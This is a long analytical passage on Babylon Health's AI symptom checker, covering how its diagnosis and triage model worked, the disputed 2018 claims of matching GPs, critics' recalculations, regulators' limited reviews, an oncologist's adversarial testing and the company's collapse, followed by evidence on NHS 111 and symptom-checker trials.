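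A network of this size can't practically store a probability for every combination of causes, since a symptom with ten possible causes has 1,024 of them. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, the version a journal published two years later, explained that the model treats each disease as causing the symptom independently of the others. Ten causes then need only ten probabilities. If one disease causes a cough in 60% of patients and another does so in 50%, the model gives a patient with both a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of having no cough, and so an 80% chance of having one.

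The software estimated the probability of each disease from the symptoms a user entered. It chose follow-up questions that would best confirm or rule out the leading candidates, then displayed the conditions that passed a threshold based on probability and severity.

Triage required a further calculation, because an unlikely disease can be the most dangerous one. For each possible piece of advice, the software multiplied the probability of each disease by the harm to a patient who had that disease and followed that advice. It added up the results, added a fixed penalty that was higher for more urgent care, and recommended the option with the lowest total. Suppose a patient's chest pain is 98% likely to be heartburn and 2% likely to be a heart attack, and the harm of staying at home with a heart attack is set at 1,000. Self-care then has an expected harm of 20. The software recommends A&E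 if the penalty for A&E is 10, but self-care if it is 30. Babylon fitted these penalties to simulated and real cases, so the company controlled the balance between under-triage and over-triage. Fixed rules overrode the calculation when a patient had red-flag symptoms.

### A hundred invented patients and seven doctors

Doctors from outside the company helped write the 100 vignettes. Each described a patient aged 16 or over with one condition that the software already covered. The software covered most conditions seen in British general practice, but no skin conditions, pregnancy problems or childhood illnesses.

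GPs played the patients. Some were Babylon employees, but none had worked on the model. They presented each case to the software and to several of the seven locum (temporary) GPs hired for the test. Babylon had used actors in 2016, but Razzaki and colleagues chose GPs because they expected them to interpret the vignettes more accurately, even if the consultations were somewhat less realistic. The doctors being tested had to choose their diagnoses from the software's list of conditions so that the judges could not tell which answers came from a human.

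The software and the doctors each produced a list of possible conditions for every case they saw. Recall was the share of lists that included the right condition. Precision was the share of listed conditions that were right. Each case had only one right answer, so a list of two conditions that included it had a precision of 50%, and a list of four had 25%. Longer lists tend to raise recall and lower precision. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

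For triage, a senior doctor set a range of acceptable advice for each case. Advice counted as "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the least urgent advice in the range, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range.

| | Babylon | Doctors' average | Range across the seven doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80.0% | 83.9% | 64.1–93.8% |
| Precision | 44.4% | 43.6% | 33.9–56.5% |
| F1 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 46.7–68.1% |
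| Safe triage | 97.0% | 93.1% | 88.2–100% |
| Appropriate triage | 90.0% | 90.5% | 85.7–94.1% |
| Vignettes seen | 100 | 57 | 47–78 |

The 80% "accuracy" in the press release was recall. The release gave the range of the doctors' scores, which makes 80% look middling, but left out their average, which was higher than Babylon's score. Six of the seven doctors had better recall than the software. The release did give the doctors' average for safety, where the software scored higher.

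The software's safety advantage came with more over-triage. Advice that was safe but not appropriate must have been too urgent, so subtracting the percentage of appropriate advice from the percentage of safe advice gives the over-triage rate. The software over-triaged 7% of its cases and under-triaged 3%, while the doctors on average over-triaged 2.6% and under-triaged 6.9%. Their total error rates were similar, but the software's errors were mostly in the cautious direction, and it over-triaged more often than any of the seven doctors. Many clinicians would accept more over-triage in return for less under-triage in emergencies, but a commissioner hoping to reduce demand might not.

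Chance could also explain part of the gap. Software exactly as safe as the average doctor would score 97 or more out of 100 about 8% of the time.

### One doctor in seven

Coiera (2018), a professor of medical informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney, reviewed the paper point by point in *Paper Review* the day after the launch. He noticed that Doctor B had seen far more cases than most of the other doctors and had done much worse at diagnosis. Without Doctor B, Coiera wrote, the humans beat Babylon on every diagnostic measure. Recalculating the averages confirms this, and also shows the effect of instead leaving out Doctor C, who had the highest recall.

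| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 80.0% | 44.4% | 57.1% |
| All seven doctors | 83.9% | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Without Doctor B | 87.2% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| Without Doctor C | 82.3% | 41.9% | 55.1% |

With all seven doctors included, the F1 scores are nearly tied. Without Doctor B, the doctors lead by 1.6 points, and without Doctor C, the software leads by two. Doctors shouldn't be excluded after the results are known, but these shifts show that the comparison depends on which doctors happened to take part. The triage result depends less on this. Without Doctor B, the doctors' average safety score rises only to 93.7%.

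Saurabh Johri, Babylon's chief scientist, replied that all the doctors were registered and regularly saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the software performed similarly to Doctors A and D. This is also correct. When the software and the seven doctors are ranked by F1 score, the software comes fourth. "On par" could mean that the software performed within the range of the individual doctors, which it did, or that it equaled the average doctor, which a sample of seven was too small to establish.

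Coiera also objected that Babylon had done no statistical testing. Johri replied that the purpose was "an initial comparison through statistical summaries". By the Wilson method, 80 correct lists out of 100 are compatible with a true recall of 71% to 87%, so the test could not show whether the software was worse than, equal to or slightly better than the average doctor. The doctors' unequal caseloads add to the uncertainty. Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the software and the doctors had evaluated identical cases, but no doctor saw all 100, and the paper gives no rule for assigning cases to doctors.

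The most impressive number in the press release was 98% accuracy on the conditions seen most often in primary care, against 52% to 99% for the doctors. Babylon calculated these figures by weighting the same 100 results by how many people get each disease in a year, although the wording suggests a separate test on common illnesses. A few very common conditions therefore dominated the scores. With this weighting, Doctor A's recall fell from 81% to 52%, largely because of one missed diagnosis. Razzaki and colleagues warned that the weighted figures were highly sensitive to a few vignettes, but the press release omitted the warning.

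### 81% on the exam, and what the 72% was

The exam is the MRCGP, which qualifies a doctor for membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). Wakeford's *MRCGP annual report* describes two formal tests, the Applied Knowledge Test and the Clinical Skills Assessment. Babylon tried its software on 15 practice questions for the knowledge test and 36 practice cases for the skills assessment. The software included the right condition in its top three for 13 of the 15 questions (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 cases (75.0%).

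The figure of 81% does not appear in the paper. It is probably the plain average of the two percentages, which is 80.8%. Counting every question equally gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. Because the samples are small, the margins are wide, from 62% to 96% for the knowledge questions and from 59% to 86% for the skills cases. Both ranges include 72%.

Reports of the launch disagree about what the 72% measured. Pulse described it as the average mark for real-life doctors, and Sifted's *The rise — and fall — of Babylon* (2023) repeated this. Razzaki and colleagues call it "the average pass mark for the past 5 years" for the whole exam, and Mobasher Butt, Babylon's medical director, said the same in a statement to MobiHealthNews. So 72% was the score a candidate needed to pass, and the press release made this easy to misread by attaching the figure to "real-life doctors". Razzaki and colleagues cite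 the RCGP's summary reports for the figure but do not show how Babylon combined the pass marks of two different tests.

Software that beats the pass mark may still do worse than the typical candidate, because most candidates score above the pass mark. The RCGP (2016) reported that 74% to 76% of attempts at each test succeeded in 2013–15. This pass rate is a third figure close to 72%, and is easy to confuse with the other two.

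The RCGP objected within hours. In a statement carried by HTN's *Apps and algorithms may support but will never replace GPs says RCGP* (2018), it pointed out that publishers compile exam-preparation questions for revision, and that these do not necessarily match the range or standard of the real exam. It called the idea that Babylon had outperformed the average candidate "dubious". Butt replied that the College had spoken before Babylon posted the paper, and that the company had presented the questions "in exactly the same format as the MRCGP exam".

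Butt was right about the timing, but the paper supports the College. MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* noted that the RCGP does not publish past papers. Babylon took the knowledge questions from the College's online self-test and the skills cases from two commercial revision books. For the skills cases, the researchers simulated a user who revealed a symptom only when the software asked about it. They used only questions about diagnosis, although the exam tests much else. Razzaki and colleagues wrote that the results did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam.

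### First on the list, or somewhere in the top three

Coiera also criticised the exam scoring. The software got credit if the right condition was anywhere in its top three, while human candidates presumably had to give one answer. For example, if a patient has angina and the software lists heartburn, angina and a panic attack, in that order, it scores a point under the top-three rule but none if only the first answer counts. A GP who acted on the first suggestion would treat the wrong illness.

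Babylon's own data show how much this rule can matter. The company also tested the software and three doctors on 30 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 Harvard audit, and scored their answers both ways.

| Right condition | Babylon | Average of three doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 70.0% (21 of 30) | 75.3% |
| In the top three | 96.7% (29 of 30) | 90.3% |

Whether the doctors or the software scored higher depended on the rule, and the margin was less than two vignettes either way. A top-three rule suits software that offers suggestions to a doctor, who can consider all of them, but it is less suitable for comparing the software with a doctor who has to choose what to treat or investigate. Babylon reported only top-three scores for the exam questions, so outsiders cannot tell how the software would have done under the stricter rule.

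### Cases the software could not get

Coiera's most serious charge was that Babylon tested the software only on cases it had a chance of getting right. The company dropped 15 vignettes from the 2015 set, including those about children, skin conditions and tetanus. For the main test, it used only cases of conditions in the software's model. The doctors could not leave out cases they found difficult.

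Johri answered that the model covered most conditions seen in British general practice, and that the 2015 audit had also tested each product only on relevant vignettes. The audit's numbers are consistent with the second point, since testing 15 triage products on all 45 vignettes would have made 675 tests and the audit reported 532. This is a good defence of the comparison with other symptom checkers, but not of the comparison with doctors, because patients do not know in advance whether the model covers their illness. If a quarter of patients had a condition it did not cover, software that was right in 80% of covered cases would be right in only 60% overall.

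Razzaki and colleagues pointed out that the restriction may also have helped the doctors, who chose from a list that always contained the right answer. The test doesn't show which effect was larger.

Coiera went too far in comparing the exercise to testing a model on its own training data. Johri said the vignettes were not used to train or adjust the system, and the paper describes separate sets for development and testing. The test cases were new to the system, although it already covered the conditions they described.

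The complaint about prior probabilities, the starting estimates of how common each disease is, holds up better. Coiera wanted to know how Babylon had tuned them, because changing them can reverse the ranking of two diseases. If a symptom is five times as likely in the rarer disease, that disease ranks first whenever the modeller estimates the other to be less than five times as common. Johri's reply did not address this, but the 2020 article partly did by describing the sources of the estimates and their range of values. It also published the 100 vignettes, so another team could test a different product on the same cases.

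### Who judged, and who typed

One independent doctor, Benjamin White of Massachusetts General Hospital, set the triage standard and rated the lists of conditions. He had helped write the vignettes. He also worked in an American emergency department, whereas the doctors being tested were British GPs. The other assessors were Babylon's own GPs. Coiera warned that this invited bias and that a proper study would use several independent assessors and measure how far they agreed.

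The results show no sign that the in-house GPs favoured their employer. They could not see which answers were the software's, and they marked the software more harshly than White did. White rated 83% of the software's lists "okay" or better, compared with an average of 90% for the doctors. One in-house GP gave the software 52% and the doctors 84%, and the other gave them 53% and 71%. Babylon then set the software to produce shorter lists and reported that it was now comparable to the doctors. But Babylon tried that setting after the scores were in, on the same vignettes, so it needed a fresh test.

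Three in-house GPs also set their own triage standards:

| Standard set by | Safe: Babylon | Safe: doctors | Appropriate: Babylon | Appropriate: doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97.0% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

The software scored as safer than the average doctor under all four standards, which is the paper's best evidence for Babylon's claim. But its lead was less than one percentage point under GP 1, who judged 16% of the software's advice too urgent. The 97% that Babylon advertised also depended on who set the standard. It was the highest of the four results, and the same advice on the same cases would have scored 81% under GP 2.

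Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) responded to the paper in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, a letter published in the medical journal The Lancet in November 2018. The year before, Fraser and Wong had helped the magazine Wired UK test several symptom checkers, and Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019). The three commended the company for describing its system in some detail and thought it might be better than the average symptom checker. But doctors had entered the data, and a lay user might describe the same illness quite differently. They concluded that the study gave no convincing evidence that the software could outperform doctors in any realistic situation and that it "might perform significantly worse", as quoted in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018).

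Babylon had already argued that none of the GPs playing patients had helped develop or test the system, so they could not have known how best to enter information. But they still had medical knowledge that could have helped them describe symptoms. The company's 2016 test suggested this effect was small, because its app scored only two points higher when a medical expert entered the cases than when actors did. However, the actors could ask a clinician for help. Neither test included sick people using the system at home.

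### What the launch added

The study tested an unreleased version of the software on written cases, all involving conditions it already covered, with GPs typing in the symptoms. Its lists of diagnoses were about as good as those of some practising GPs, and its triage advice was more cautious than theirs and probably somewhat safer. These results were enough to justify a trial with patients. Megan Mahoney, a Stanford doctor who co-wrote the paper and helped with the written cases, told Undark that it was "great for an internal validation study" and that she would not bring such software into a medical practice on that evidence alone.

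At the launch, Babylon turned this into a claim about patients. Replying to Finnikin, a GP and research fellow, in *Babylon’s ‘chatbot’ claims were no more than clever PR*, a Babylon spokesperson wrote that the results showed anyone, whatever their location or wealth, could have health advice "on-par with top-rated practising clinicians". The study included no patients and did not test whether its doctors were top-rated. Finnikin complained that the paper looked like a journal article, with the company's name where the journal's would be, and had no conflict-of-interest statement. The launch venue also lent the claim credibility. The press release named the Royal College of Physicians as a collaborator, but the paper does not mention the college, which later joined the RCGP and the British Medical Association in questioning the claims.

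Newspapers went further. *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive* (Jackson, 2018) reported a chatbot said to perform as well as doctors "or even better". In reply to the Lancet letter, Johri said that Babylon had never meant to claim that its AI could do better than doctors in natural settings. In 2019 the company told Undark that some media outlets might have misinterpreted it. Some had, but the comparison with "practicing clinicians", the 81% and the unexplained 98% were all in Babylon's own release.

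In July 2018 Babylon promised a more extensive, peer-reviewed study later that year, and in November it said a larger, real-world study was under way. The journal article published in November 2020 reported the same 100 vignettes and seven doctors. It added a conflict-of-interest statement and confidence intervals for the doctors' averages, and left out the exam. Baker and colleagues still listed studies in real clinics as future work.

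## 2018 to 2023: the commissioned evaluation, the regulators and Babylon's collapse

NHS patients were already using Babylon's app before the company had delivered the larger study it promised. GP at Hand began as an ordinary surgery in Fulham, west London, which started offering digital appointments in November 2017. Patients who joined had to leave their previous GP and register with the Fulham practice. They could then book a phone or video consultation at any hour, usually to take place within two hours, and attend one of five London clinics if a doctor needed to examine them. Babylon, as a subcontractor, supplied the app, the senior managers and about 140 GPs. The app included the symptom checker, but patients could book a GP without using it.

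The practice had 2,500 patients when the digital service began and 74,358 by January 2020, according to *Babylon GP at Hand update* (2020), a briefing for councillors by the local commissioner, Hammersmith and Fulham CCG. No public body had to choose Babylon for this growth to happen. National rules let GP practices register people from outside their area, and NHS England's fact sheet *GP at Hand* confirms that the service ran under the practice's existing NHS contract. The practice picked its own software supplier, on terms that NHS England called commercially sensitive, so there was no procurement in which a commissioner could have demanded proof of an accuracy claim.

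Hammersmith and Fulham's commissioners had to approve new locations, and NHS England could object. NHS England formally objected to a large further roll-out, and in March 2018 the two bodies invited bids for an independent evaluation worth £250,000.

### The Ipsos MORI evaluation

The research company Ipsos MORI won the contract and worked with the York Health Economics Consortium and Chris Salisbury, a primary care researcher at the University of Bristol. They set out to measure the service's effect on its patients, the wider health system and the GP workforce. They did not set out to assess whether the symptom checker gave correct advice.

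The evaluators warned in their interim report of December 2018 that the evaluation would "not include a comprehensive assessment" of the symptom checker, and that their evidence on the safety of the whole service would be only qualitative, according to Pulse's *Babylon GP at Hand evaluation will not determine whether service is ‘safe’*. A summary by Londonwide LMCs, which represents London's GPs, *Ipsos Mori interim report on the independent evaluation* (2018), said more bluntly that the evaluators would not assess the safety of the tool. Londonwide LMCs' chief executive, Michelle Drage, called this disappointing and argued that Babylon should pay for independent, peer-reviewed research itself.

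Ipsos MORI published the final report on 23 May 2019. The evaluators, Salisbury, Quigley and colleagues, later described their methods in a journal article, *Private Video Consultation Services and the Future of Primary Care* (2020). They used three sources of evidence: an online survey of patients, interviews, and routine NHS data on activity. They had no information on patients' presenting problems, health outcomes or referrals. Without patients' complaints and eventual diagnoses, they could not have measured the symptom checker's accuracy even if the commissioners had asked them to. The only data the article cites on the safety of the automated triage are from Babylon's own 2018 paper.

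The survey went to 23,073 patients, and 1,452 (6.3%) replied. For comparison, the evaluators matched the GP at Hand patients with Londoners who had answered the national GP Patient Survey. They used propensity score matching, which uses characteristics such as age, work and long-term illness to estimate how likely a person is to belong to one group rather than the other, then pairs people with similar scores.

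| Answer | GP at Hand | Matched patients |
|---|---|---|
| Making an appointment was "very good" | 65% | 23% |
| Overall experience was "very good" | 58% | 35% |
| Definitely had confidence and trust in the professional | 72% | 57% |
| Needs were definitely met at the last appointment | 64% | 56% |

GP at Hand led by 42 points on booking and by 8 points on whether the appointment met the patient's needs. Patients were mainly rating access, and the questions about care concerned the doctor or nurse, so the survey did not evaluate the chatbot. Of the respondents, 71% thought the care was better than at their previous practice and 11% thought it was worse.

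The low response rate weakens all of these results. The 1,038 people who preferred GP at Hand were 4.5% of those who received the survey, and the views of the 94% who did not respond are unknown. Matching on age and illness cannot correct for this, because satisfied patients may be more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones of the same age. Many dissatisfied patients had probably left already. About one patient in four deregistered, compared with one in six at other practices, and those who left typically did so after two weeks. The evaluators interviewed four former patients and, according to Digital Health, called the reasons for leaving a "key gap".

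### Young patients and emergency visits

Ninety-four per cent of GP at Hand's patients were under 45, and 84% were in paid work. Only 0.28% were over 70, compared with 12% at an average English practice. Two thirds lived in more affluent areas. General practitioners complained that the service took the patients who were easier to care for, along with the payment for each, and left the rest to neighbouring practices.

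The patients' age also matters for judging the software. Heart attacks and strokes are rare in people under 45, so a tool that missed many of them could be used in this population for a long time without an obvious disaster. A clean record at GP at Hand would be weak evidence of how well the tool would perform for people in their seventies.

After joining GP at Hand, patients made 38 fewer visits to A&E per 1,000 people, and Matthew Noble, a Babylon medical director, told Pulse that the service was saving the NHS time and money. But the evaluators found the same pattern among Londoners who joined other practices. People often look for a new GP when they are ill, so their use of A&E and NHS 111 peaks just before they register and falls afterwards. The evaluators therefore could not tell whether GP at Hand had any effect of its own. Even if Babylon had caused the whole drop, the saving would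 be about £6 a patient, based on Noble's figure of £160 for an average visit.

In the survey, 47% of patients said they consulted more regularly than at their previous practice, and 8% less regularly. They had an estimated average of 4.3 consultations a year, above the national figure for their age, although they had fewer long-term illnesses than similar people elsewhere. The higher use could reflect unmet need or demand created by easy access, but the evaluators would again have needed data on what was wrong with the patients to tell which. Babylon also withheld the cost and productivity of its staff as commercially confidential, so the evaluators could not determine whether the service was affordable.

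### Birmingham

Babylon applied in 2018 to open GP at Hand in Birmingham. NHS England objected because patients there might lose access to local screening and immunisation programmes. It withdrew the objection in February 2019, three months before the evaluation came out. The Independent's *Virtual GP service allowed to expand out of London* reported that senior doctors called the decision "disappointing and premature".

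The commissioners' committee gave its formal approval on 18 June 2019, 26 days after the evaluation was published, and the service opened the next morning with a limit of 2,600 patients, according to Digital Health's *GP at Hand to go live in Birmingham after expansion is approved* (2019). The committee could read the evaluation before it voted, but the main obstacle had gone before publication. Neither decision depended on the symptom checker, which the evaluation would not have helped to assess.

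In November 2019 NHS England objected to a Manchester branch of Babylon GP at Hand (BGPaH) because, in the words of Hammersmith and Fulham CCG, the change would "currently put the safety of BGPaH's patients at serious risk". The commissioners responded by returning to the kind of assurance work they had done for Birmingham, which had covered matters such as recalling patients for screening.

### What the other bodies examined

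NHS England had assessed the symptom checker itself in 2018, but through paperwork. Its clinical safety officer for London, Phil Koczan, reviewed three "safety cases" from Babylon, including one for the AI symptom checker. The NHS safety standard for health software, DCB 0129, requires a manufacturer to list the ways its product could harm a patient, estimate how likely and serious each one is, and record what it has done about them, and the safety case sets out that reasoning. *Breakthrough for GP at Hand app as safety constraints lifted* (National Health Executive, 2018) reports that Koczan concluded that each safety case met the NHS standard and that Babylon had used "a robust assessment methodology".

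The review is a useful check on whether a company has thought about its hazards. It does not establish that the chatbot can recognise a heart attack, because the reviewer reads the company's account of its controls without entering symptoms into the chatbot. The review still had consequences. Hammersmith and Fulham had discouraged or barred some groups from registering with GP at Hand, including pregnant women and people with complex physical or mental illness, but dropped those restrictions after the review, according to Digital Health's *GP at Hand receives green light in NHS England safety assessment* (2018). In 2020, when reporters asked about the lack of peer-reviewed studies, Babylon answered that the NHS had validated its technology as safe.

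The CQC inspected the practice on 30 and 31 January 2019. Its *GP at hand* (2019) rates the practice "good" overall but "requires improvement" for effective care, mainly because too few patients had childhood immunisations and cancer screening. Inspectors also advised the practice to set up a system for following up patients with particularly worrying symptoms. Without one, the practice would have had trouble noticing when advice from clinicians or software had been wrong.

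The inspectors wrote two sentences about the chatbot, recording that it was a Class I medical device and that it "does not triage patients" because it was an optional tool providing health information. That is hard to reconcile with Babylon's launch seven months earlier, when the company advertised its AI's triage as 97% safe. If the tool only gave information, the inspectors had no reason to test its triage. The description also fit the chatbot's device class, because a claim to match clinicians at diagnosis could have moved it into Class IIa.

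In *Babylon Healthcare Services Ltd*, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints about British advertisements, upheld all three complaints against GP at Hand. Posters on the London Underground, a Facebook post, the website and the app all promised that people could "See an NHS GP in minutes". The ASA found them misleading because they did not make clear that patients had to leave their own GP, that only people living or working near the clinics could join, and that registration could take a week or more. Eight people had complained, but none of them raised the chatbot's accuracy, and the advertisements predated the claim that it could match doctors.

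The MHRA was the body most directly concerned with the question, and it worked in private. It began to analyse safety concerns about Babylon's chatbot in 2018, according to *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021). That year Babylon said it had answered the agency's questions and was not under formal investigation, according to Medical Brief's summary of press coverage. The MHRA would not discuss a named company.

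| Body | What it examined | Did it test the chatbot's advice? |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England, 2018 | Babylon's safety documents | No |
| Ipsos MORI, 2018–19 | Patients' views, staff, use of other services | No |
| CQC, 2019 | The practice's care, records and management | No |
| ASA | Claims about registration, area and waiting time | No |
| MHRA, from 2018 | Safety concerns about the chatbot | Not disclosed |

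Each of these bodies did roughly what its remit required, but a commissioner who counted the approvals could easily have believed that somebody had checked the 97% figure. The lack of a check mattered because some patients dealt only with the software. Babylon said that up to 30% of its interactions took place through the AI alone, according to MedCity News (2021).

### An oncologist's 2,400 tests

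The most persistent tester of Babylon's chatbot was David Watkins, a consultant oncologist at the Royal Marsden, a London cancer hospital, who did the testing unpaid. He entered invented patients with common complaints or red-flag symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, and posted videos of the replies on Twitter as @DrMurphy11. MedCity News reported that when he entered a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, the app suggested gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, or a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disease. A doctor would want to rule out a heart attack first, and a patient who reads "gastritis" might delay seeking help.

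Watkins first raised concerns in 2017. In May 2018, when he thought the flaws had become critical, he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators. He told Pulse that he received no acknowledgement. He wrote to the MHRA again in February 2019 and received a reply in August. In February 2020 he gave up his anonymity, presenting his findings at the Royal Society of Medicine and appearing on the BBC's *Newsnight*.

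Babylon answered with a press release that called Watkins a "troll". After going through the app's records of his use, the company reported that he had spent hundreds of hours running 2,400 tests, raised concerns about fewer than 100 of them, and posted "over 6,000 misleading attacks". A panel of its senior clinicians had examined the concerns and found 20 "genuine errors", which the company had corrected. Babylon also said Watkins had refused to meet its doctors. He said he had just had what he felt were constructive conversations with its leaders at the Royal Society of Medicine, and that the statement amounted to a warning to anyone else with concerns. Pulse's *Babylon launches ‘troll’ attack on doctor who tested AI app* includes both accounts.

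*AI chatbot maker Babylon Health attacks clinician in PR stunt* (2020), All Thinks Tech's copy of a TechCrunch article, uses the company's numbers to calculate an error rate of 20 in 2,400, or 0.8%. That rate is not a sound basis for reassurance, or for alarm when applied to the millions of uses Babylon claimed.

The 20 errors include only those that Watkins reported and Babylon's own panel accepted. Nobody has published an assessment of the other 2,300 or so tests. Watkins was looking for missed emergencies and may not have reported tests in which the chatbot sent a healthy person to A&E, so the count could largely omit over-triage. The tests also ran over about three years, during which Babylon changed its software, so the total covers several versions.

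Watkins was also looking for failures, and a tester who finds one will naturally try small variations on it, so the 2,400 tests were not a sample of patients. Suppose a chatbot misjudges one in ten patients with chest pain, and chest pain accounts for 2% of its use. Its error rate from this fault is 0.2% across all users, or 2,000 people in every million. A tester who enters only chest pain cases will see the same software fail 10% of the time, and one who keeps repeating a script that fails will see it fail every time. Converting a tester's failure rate into a rate for patients requires knowing how often real users bring each complaint, which Babylon knew and Watkins did not.

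Adversarial testing of this kind is still good evidence for some conclusions. One reproducible failure refutes a claim that a product is always safe, and Babylon had reported its 2016 symptom checker as 100% safe. Unlike an average score, a failure also gives developers and regulators a specific fault to look for. Anyone can rerun the same case after an update to see whether the company has fixed it. Watkins wrote in 2020 that some basic flaws he had reported in 2017 remained. Keith Grimes, Babylon's clinical innovation director, called the findings "old news". Babylon did not say which 20 errors it had fixed, so outsiders could not check whether the faults from 2017 were among them.

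The company also defended the chatbot by saying that "not one single patient" had reported harm, according to Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020). Millions of uses without reported harm would be strong evidence of safety if someone had followed up the users, but as far as the public record shows, nobody had. A person whose heart attack the app mistook for gastritis might not have reported it because they never connected their hospital stay with the app, or because they died.

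Babylon made one reasonable proposal, that Watkins publish all his tests for an independent expert to assess. A complete set would have been more informative than a selection, but the company evidently had the records too, since it had counted the tests, and could have given them to an outside assessor itself. Critics on Twitter pointed out that Babylon had yet to publish a randomised trial of the chatbot. The press release ended with a note that Babylon's AI tools "provide information only" and do not give a diagnosis.

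### The regulator's private view

Watkins met the MHRA in October 2020. In December, Duncan McPherson, the agency's clinical director for devices, wrote to him: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The letter became public in March 2021, when several news outlets reported it.

McPherson also explained that several of the issues fell outside the agency's remit and that new powers over such software were no longer planned, so little might follow. Lintern says these powers would have classed the chatbot as a medical device, but it was already a Class I device. The abandoned change was presumably the stricter European classification, which Britain did not adopt after leaving the European Union. Babylon said it was applying for European certification anyway.

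The letter contains no error rate, and McPherson did not declare the chatbot unsafe. The concerns he shared may also have gone beyond the software's mistakes. All Global News' *UK's MHRA says it has concerns about Babylon Health* reports that the company's handling of safety complaints, and its promotion of the chatbot as a diagnostic tool, worried Watkins more than any single fault. Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about its product's safety and had imposed no penalty, and that it had passed several independent assessments in the previous three years. All of this may be true, but none of the assessments described above tested the chatbot's advice.

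Four days after Lintern's article, someone asked the MHRA for its correspondence with doctors about Babylon since March 2019. The agency refused. MHRA's *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021) cites section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information that another law forbids an authority to release. The other law was section 237 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which covers information that a public authority obtains through its work about a business that still exists. McPherson had already told Watkins that confidentiality prevented the agency from discussing any specific investigation.

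Such a rule can be defended because an unproven complaint could ruin a sound product, but it disadvantaged buyers. Babylon had partnerships with three NHS trusts at the time. Their managers could learn from a newspaper that the regulator shared a doctor's concerns, but the public record did not show which faults the MHRA had in mind or whether Babylon had fixed them. Registration gave them no information either, because Babylon had classified its own device.

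### The end of the company

In early 2021 the press reported that Babylon might reach a stock market valuation of $4 billion, and its shares began trading in New York that October. By 2022 the company was in serious financial trouble. Its ten-year agreement with the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust ended that year, eight years early. In August 2022 Babylon said that the NHS contracts it was giving up, together with the Birmingham branch of GP at Hand, made up less than 1% of its UK revenue, and it announced two new clinics in London.

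A year later Babylon closed its American business and put much of its British business into administration, a form of insolvency, according to NHS For Sale. In September 2023 a new British arm of eMed bought the UK operations, including the GP practice, which had about 100,000 patients and continued as eMed GP at Hand. Babylon collapsed for financial reasons, and no regulator or commissioner had publicly found against its chatbot by then.

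Former staff became more willing to talk after the company failed. MedCity News' *Babylon Health’s CEO ‘Should Spend Some Time With Elizabeth Holmes’* reports that a former employee publicly called the AI engine faulty. It adds that Watkins had for years received anonymous emails from employees who shared his concerns but were afraid to say so openly. A former employee of a bankrupt company may have a grievance, and neither the accusation nor Watkins's videos measured the engine's accuracy. But the staff had seen the system from inside, and the press release of February 2020 makes their fear of speaking out easier to understand.

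The public bodies did not later investigate who had been right. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would commission an independent review of its relationship with Babylon and of the results, the Department of Health and Social Care replied that it had no current plans to. Its answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, referred to the 2019 Ipsos MORI evaluation, which had left out the symptom checker. Powell's academic study, *Deceptive Stories About Scale* (2026), argues that Babylon's emphasis on growing quickly undermined equal access to care and the authority of clinicians' knowledge within the NHS, and encouraged obfuscation.

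## 2019 to 2025: tests with real patients and in national services

While Babylon's chatbot went without an official accuracy test, researchers began testing symptom checkers on people who were ill at the time and tracing what happened to callers after telephone triage.

### What a vignette leaves out

Patients, unlike doctors who type in vignettes, may struggle to describe the problem in terms the software recognises. They also have to understand its follow-up questions and act on the result. Suppose a tool gives the right advice in 90% of cases when given correct information, 85% of users enter correct information and 70% follow the advice. If these three things are unrelated, about 54% of users get sound advice and act on it (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.70), whereas doctors typing in vignettes would get 90% in a test.

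The largest body of evidence on the last step comes from telephone triage. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million NHS 111 calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber to hospital records. Of the callers told to go to A&E between 2013 and 2017, 69% reached a major A&E department within two days. Some of the others may have gone to a minor injuries unit, which the data did not cover. Of those given self-care advice, 18% went to A&E anyway, half of them within about an hour of calling. The self-care group also included people who had hung up before hearing any advice.

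Some patients were right to ignore the advice. Hospitals admitted 37% of the people who went to A&E after the service recommended self-care or primary care, and nearly 60% of those aged 75 or over who went despite self-care advice. Distrusting bad advice partly protects patients from under-triage, so a tool that people trust more could do more harm at the same error rate.

### The review behind NHS 111 online

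The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), which funds health research in England, commissioned the 2019 review of symptom checkers by Chambers and colleagues. They searched the literature up to spring 2018, after NHS 111 online had launched, and found 27 studies described in 29 publications.

Six of the studies reported on safety, and none found a problem. But most were short and small, and some covered only influenza or only university students, who are seldom seriously ill. Chambers and colleagues therefore concluded that the studies showed no evidence of harm, which is weaker than evidence that there was no harm, and warned against applying the findings to a service with millions of users.

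The findings on triage accuracy were inconsistent. At one student health centre, a prototype agreed with GPs in 39% of cases. A Dutch website advised 85% of its users to see a doctor, including some whose symptoms were suitable for self-care. Only Babylon's own evaluations found software clearly as good as or better than clinicians.

Evidence about demand for health services was no firmer. In a randomised trial of Internet Doctor, a British website for coughs, colds and similar infections, patients with access to the site saw doctors less often than the control group but were ill for longer. They also phoned NHS Direct, the predecessor of 111, more often, partly because the site sent people who needed treatment there, so some of the work had moved from doctors to the phone line.

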